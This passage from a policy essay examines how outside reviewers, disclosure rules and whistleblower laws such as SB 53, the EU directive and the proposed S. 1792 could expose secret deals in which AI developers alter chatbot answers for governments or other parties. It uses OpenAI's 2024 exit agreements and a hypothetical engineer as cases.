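The developer also might not have to document whether the model follows its spec on this subject. Chan reads the duty as covering only behaviours connected with systemic risks. Harmful manipulation is one of those risks, so the duty probably covers rules against deceiving or manipulating users, but not a rule to obey the law. A regulator could argue that giving slanted political answers to millions of people is manipulation. A developer would reply that a short, vague answer manipulates nobody, and it would have a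 reasonable case if the answers concerned only one president.

The simplest reform would add one question to Measure 7.1, asking which outside parties had requested any of the behaviours described and in which versions. The Office already receives the specs and must keep business secrets, so this would be a small burden on developers. But the code exists to control systemic risks, and companies might refuse to sign a version that also covered their ordinary contracts. The Office also has no general duty to tell the public what it finds, so users would gain nothing unless the reform required it to publish its conclusions.

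### When the developer leaves a deal out

If a reviewer sees only the deals the developer chooses to list, the reviewer can judge those deals accurately and still miss others. An omitted agreement may change the meaning of the listed ones, as Informix's side letters did, and the person who signs a statement that the list is complete may not know about the omission.

Like an auditor, the reviewer can trace a random sample of changes back to whoever requested them. Suppose this leads to eight requests from outside parties, and all eight are on the list. If a share m of such requests were missing from the list, the chance of finding none missing among n would be

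(1 − m)ⁿ

If m were about 31%, a sample of eight requests would still have a 5% chance of showing no omissions. To bring that 31% below 5%, the reviewer would need 59 traced requests with no omissions, which may be more than a developer has. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that hidden deals are as easy to trace as disclosed ones.

Reviewers could learn things from private conversations with staff that are missing from the records. METR proposed in October that developers allow such conversations, according to NDTV. An engineer might tell a reviewer about an odd request without having to go to a journalist. But managers can often guess who talked, particularly when only three people worked on a change, and a developer could limit knowledge of a deal to people it trusts to keep quiet.

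### Reviewers who hope to be invited back

Companies choose their confidential reviewers, and the reviewers depend on the companies for access, as hired auditors do. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. But it says that companies it works with have given it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

This has not stopped METR from publicly criticizing Anthropic. In May it published a review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion, partly because of the small sample and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. Such criticism is reassuring, though outsiders cannot know what a reviewer decided not to pursue.

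Less established reviewers may feel more pressure. Anthropic has let the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio review one chapter of its August risk report on terms that require approval before publication. It also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. That prospect may not change SecureBio's work, but Anthropic decides whether to grant the extra access and freedom.

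A developer could give a reviewer a five-year contract that it can't end early, or an independent body could assign reviewers. A long contract removes the immediate threat of dismissal, but the reviewer will still think about renewal in the fifth year and may grow friendly with the staff. Assignment by an independent body would make the reviewer less dependent on the developer. But developers would object to giving a reviewer they didn't choose access to secrets worth billions of dollars, and few organisations have the skills to do the reviews, so the body might keep assigning the same two or three.

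Several companies could also submit to the same review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies could begin operating outside the companies' control. METR said the process gave it more editorial independence than earlier ones had. If a company dropped out after a bad verdict while its competitors stayed, people would notice. But the companies might all prefer a lenient reviewer and could press for one together.

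### Who decides what the public hears

A reviewer who can't publish may find that a deal breaks a promise and be unable to warn anyone. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and reviewers with Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish. Under METR's terms for the November assessment, Anthropic could in principle have redacted the facts behind a finding but not the finding's existence.

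The developer and the reviewer could agree on the possible verdicts about deals before the reviewer sees anything. On a set date each year, the reviewer would publish one of four statements: every deal fits the commitments, at least one does not, the developer withheld information needed to decide, or the review did not take place. The developer then couldn't negotiate the wording after learning the result. The public would also know that something had gone wrong if the date passed without a statement.

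The drawback is that four statements carry little information. "At least one does not" could refer to a trivial breach in a product with 200 users or to one that affects political answers given to a hundred million people. The reviewer could be allowed to add how serious the breach is and which product it affects, but the developer could argue that each added detail reveals a secret. An independent judge or arbitrator could settle such disputes within, say, two weeks. That would be fairer than letting the developer decide, though it would cost more and reveal the secret to another person.

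### When a government reviews its own deal

Governments have the legal powers and security clearances that private reviewers lack, so they are the obvious choice for reviewing classified agreements. But a government that is also a party to the agreement has a conflict of interest and could define the commitments narrowly. Britain did not have this conflict with Huawei, because it wanted secure networks and had not asked Huawei for a secret favour. The Pentagon would have this conflict if it reviewed its own request for models that rarely refuse.

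Nobody connected with a deal should review it. Within one country, a legislative committee or a court could do the review. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full version of METR's report, and Congress could demand a contract in the same way. Its members can see classified material and do not answer to the president. But a committee led by the president's party may not investigate thoroughly, and one led by the opposition may leak what it finds. Judges are more insulated from politics, and one approved the agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers over song lyrics. But judges normally act only when someone brings a case, and users would not know they had grounds for one if a chatbot had been altered secretly.

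A reviewer from another country would have no stake in protecting the president. The AI Office, for example, could examine what a developer had promised a government outside the EU. This could work for a commercial chatbot that Europeans also use, since the developer already reports to the Office, but no defence ministry would accept it for a military system. The Office would also have a conflict of interest if the request came from the Commission or an EU member state. METR, another possible reviewer, works with the British government's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the AI Office, so it too would have to step aside from some deals or disclose the connection.

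## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of whistleblowers

Employees may know about a deal that no published document or outside test reveals. Informix's auditors learned of its side agreements from current and former staff. Someone inside an AI company could similarly tell a regulator which government had asked for a change to a model and what the company had promised. But in 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing a lot of money if they spoke against the company.

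On 17 May that year, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox's reporter, quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

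Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Days later, Vox obtained documents that cast doubt on his account. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, they showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, though his signature doesn't prove that he read the clause. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism.

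On 1 July, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC, the US securities regulator, about their complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from reporting securities violations to the SEC and made them give up any reward for doing so. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede such reports. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that staff allegedly needed approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities, and that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

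### How the terms could have protected a secret deal

Suppose someone left a developer on these terms, knowing that it had secretly agreed to soften its chatbot's answers about a president. An ordinary confidentiality clause would already forbid that person from revealing the contract. The ban on criticism would also make it risky to confirm a researcher's observation that the answers had become vaguer, or to say that the company's published spec was misleading. If the former employee didn't reply to a journalist, the journalist could not tell whether they knew nothing or had promised to stay silent, because the promise was also secret.

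OpenAI may never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat alone could deter former employees from speaking. A former employee would have had to weigh the possible loss of $2 million against an uncertain chance that speaking would change anything.

The terms did not prevent every leak. Someone gave Vox the exit papers, and someone gave Adweek OpenAI's pitch to publishers. But many people had seen those documents, so the company would have had more trouble identifying the sources than if a side agreement had leaked.

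OpenAI dropped the extra penalty for criticism but kept ordinary confidentiality obligations. A former employee can now say that OpenAI is too close to a government, but generally cannot hand over a contract that proves it unless the law protects the disclosure.

### Who may report what

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, has protected some AI employees since January 2026 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act itself. The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI, but US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would create one.

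| | SB 53 | EU directive | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including former staff, contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to serious dangers, and lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
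| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power to act | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |

Under all three, employees need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and covered by the law, but they don't have to prove it.

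### An engineer finds a suspicious training job

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer is assigned to fine-tune the company's consumer chatbot on 3,000 sample answers about a border dispute. Every answer presents one foreign government's claim as settled and omits the other side's case. The file includes a note thanking that government's embassy for its comments. The engineer concludes that the company has made a deal. The arrangement breaks no law and puts nobody in physical danger.

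California's SB 53 would almost certainly not protect the engineer, because the engineer's job is to train models, not to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague on the safety team would qualify as a covered employee but would still need something reportable. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Slanted answers about a border do not meet this definition.

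Under the law's transparency rules, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses whenever it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The colleague could report the company for publishing nothing if the altered chatbot counted as substantially modified, but training on 3,000 answers would probably not count.

An older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects ordinary employees, and SB 53 leaves it in force. It covers employees who reasonably believe their employer is breaking a state or federal law and report it to the authorities or a manager. If the company advertises its chatbot as politically neutral, the engineer might reasonably believe that the secret training makes the advertising unlawfully deceptive. A company's public promises can therefore give an employee grounds for a protected report about a deal that would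 otherwise be lawful.

**The European Union.** If the engineer works in the company's Dublin office, the argument about deceptive advertising might also work, because the directive covers consumer protection as well as the AI Act. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking them, so it protects the engineer in reporting a wider range of conduct than American law does. But it gives no protection if the deal neither breaks EU law nor defeats its purpose.

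The engineer could report to the EU's AI Office, which opened an online channel in November 2025 for reports of suspected violations of the AI Act. People can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous while exchanging further messages with the Office. The engineer might report that the company had left the altered chatbot out of documents it was required to give the Office. An engineer in California could also use the channel, but the directive would probably be little help if a Californian employer then fired them.

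The directive also protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public because they reasonably believe that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. This second protection could matter a great deal when a government has asked for the change. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects disclosures to the press.

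A proposed federal law, S. 1792, would cover the engineer as an employee, but it would not cover a report about a lawful deal that endangers nobody. The engineer might not know that the deal was lawful, however. US law requires some people who do political work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department, and the engineer might reasonably suspect that the company should have registered. If the chatbot had tens of millions of American users, the engineer could also argue that it endangered national security. Both arguments would be much weaker if the 3,000 answers favoured a hotel chain instead.

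The danger must be "substantial and specific", and the company must have failed to respond to it appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the second requirement. They warn that an employer could call almost any response appropriate. A developer with a secret deal, for example, might cite a short review by its lawyers.

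Luskin identifies another gap in the bill, which does not cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. By the same logic, a deal would not be reportable under the bill just because it contradicted a developer's published spec. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections.

### Trade secrets and classified work

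The 3,000 answers and the contract behind them may both be trade secrets, but this usually does not prevent a report that the law protects. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, S. 1792 would prevent employees from signing away their rights, and the EU directive allows people to disclose trade secrets when necessary to reveal a breach. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

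These exceptions don't apply if the engineer doesn't suspect a violation. The company could then fire the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and perhaps sue. Trade secrecy is therefore the greatest obstacle in the case this example began with, a lawful deal that physically harms nobody but that users would want to know about.

Even a protected report may never reach those users, because California exempts reports made under SB 53 from its public records law. The attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but must first seriously consider trade secrets and national security.

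Classification is a more serious barrier. S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts, and giving classified papers to someone without a clearance is generally a crime. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. An OpenAI employee who worked on the Pentagon's classified contract could still take a concern to someone with clearance, such as the department's inspector general, but that official could not simply publish it. Gitau and colleagues note that existing law protects employees of federal contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. According to Newsroom America, a bill to expand those protections was on the US House schedule for 30 November 2026.

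### The federal bill runs out of time

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. His office later announced that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill only as introduced. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, in late September. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

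*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Bills that have not passed by then expire. S. 1792 and its House companion would need new sponsors' signatures, bill numbers and committee referrals. They would lose little progress, because the Senate bill had never left its committee, and a bill with supporters in both parties could return quickly.

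Congress might instead include whistleblower protections in a broader law. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, two House members released a draft in June 2026 that combined such protections with a three-year ban on state laws governing how companies develop models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the office of one sponsor, Lori Trahan, expected the draft to bring frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A federal law could therefore add new protections but also displace some of California's.

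### What employees could still lose

S. 1792 would entitle an employee who suffered retaliation to reinstatement, damages and twice the lost pay. But the bill does not mention equity, which OpenAI had threatened to take away from departing employees. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity.

Suppose half of such an engineer's pay is equity, and a company illegally keeps the engineer out of work for a year. If a court counts only salary, the lost pay is about $279,000. Doubling that gives $557,000, which only replaces what the engineer would have earned. If the court also counted equity, the award would be about $1.1 million. A court might award the missing equity as ordinary damages, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as thin and contested.

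Foreign employees may also risk losing the right to live in the United States, because their visas depend on their employer. The bill does not address this. It also does not explicitly forbid companies from writing intimidating confidentiality agreements, even though employees could not waive their rights by signing them. An employee who believed such an agreement was enforceable might stay silent. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

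The bill may also leave outside testers unprotected. Someone who works for an independent evaluator is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer, so they may not count as a "covered individual" when reporting the developer's conduct.

### Few people see both the contract and the change

The engineer in the example learned of the embassy's involvement only because somebody forgot to delete a note. A more careful company would have removed it, and the engineer would have seen 3,000 one-sided answers with no explanation. The work might be divided like this:

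| Person | What they know about the agreement | What they know about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Government relations manager | Who asked and what the company promised | Nothing technical |
| Lawyer | The written terms | Nothing technical |
| Product manager | That an outside party complained | What the answers should emphasise |
| Writer of the sample answers | Nothing | The instructions for writing them |
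| Engineer | Nothing | The data and the training job |
| Tester | Nothing | How the answers changed |
| Senior executive | Who asked and what the company promised | A short summary |

Only the product manager and the executive know something about both halves. Suppose anyone who understood the whole arrangement had a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With two such people, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If all seven understood it, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The chance for these two may be lower than 10%, because both helped arrange the change and could be blamed for it.

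Two partial reports can sometimes make up for this. The engineer could report the data, and the lawyer's assistant could separately report an odd promise made to an embassy. If both wrote to California's attorney general, an investigator might connect the reports. If one wrote to the attorney general and the other to a journalist, probably nobody would connect them.

Better internal records would let more people see the whole deal. If an internal change log listed who requested each change and under which contract, the engineer would see the embassy's name before starting the job. A manager who wanted to hide the embassy's involvement would have to make a false entry, which an auditor could later check against the contract.

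A duty to report would make speaking up less like an accusation, because an engineer who did so would be following a rule. The developer could require that anyone who receives an outside request to change a model's answers about a government, company or person send it to a compliance team within, say, 15 days. A manager who concealed a request would then be breaking the rule. SB 53 gives developers the same 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law could require developers to pass the reports about outside requests to a regulator, although it would need a clear threshold to exclude ordinary customer feedback.

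SB 53 already requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel, but only for covered employees with concerns about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Developers must give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone accused in them. A company could open the same channel to all staff and to concerns about undisclosed deals. The exception for accused officers would need care, because an engineer might name only the government relations manager, not knowing that the chief executive had approved the deal, and the chief executive would then receive the report.

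### How staff have raised concerns

Much of the public evidence about how employees view these channels comes from people who were unhappy with them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An undisclosed deal to change a model's behavior could also be legal, in which case those laws might not protect an employee who reported it.

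Several people have spoken publicly since then, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). His warning spread widely, but it was about the industry's general direction, so he could give it without revealing a contract. Someone exposing a deal would probably need to disclose confidential details to be believed.

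Companies may ignore employees who complain internally. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk objecting.

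These cases do not show how often internal channels work, because employees have little reason to tell a newspaper about a concern the company has resolved. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized, combined figures each year on the disclosures received from covered employees. The figures will not include engineers who saw something troubling but had no right to use the reporting system.

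### Legitimate secrets and mistaken reports

Broader protection could expose information that should stay private, such as military secrets or the details of a personal settlement. Competitors and foreign governments might also encourage leaks. The law can reduce these dangers by protecting reports to a confidential recipient more readily than disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if other channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They would never protect public disclosure of classified information.

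Employees need more than one safe recipient for their reports, because the recipient, like a confidential reviewer, should have no part in the deal. A state attorney general or an opposition member of Congress would be more independent than a federal agency if the deal is with the White House, although either might use the report for political advantage.

An honest employee can also be wrong. The 3,000 answers about the border might correct an earlier model that had wrongly favoured the other country, and the embassy might only have checked place names. A public accusation would then harm the company and embarrass people who had done nothing wrong. But a confidential investigator could establish this quickly by asking for the earlier answers and the correspondence with the embassy. Employees can also seek advice before they report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helped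 produce Gitau and colleagues' analysis, runs a service that lets them question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information.
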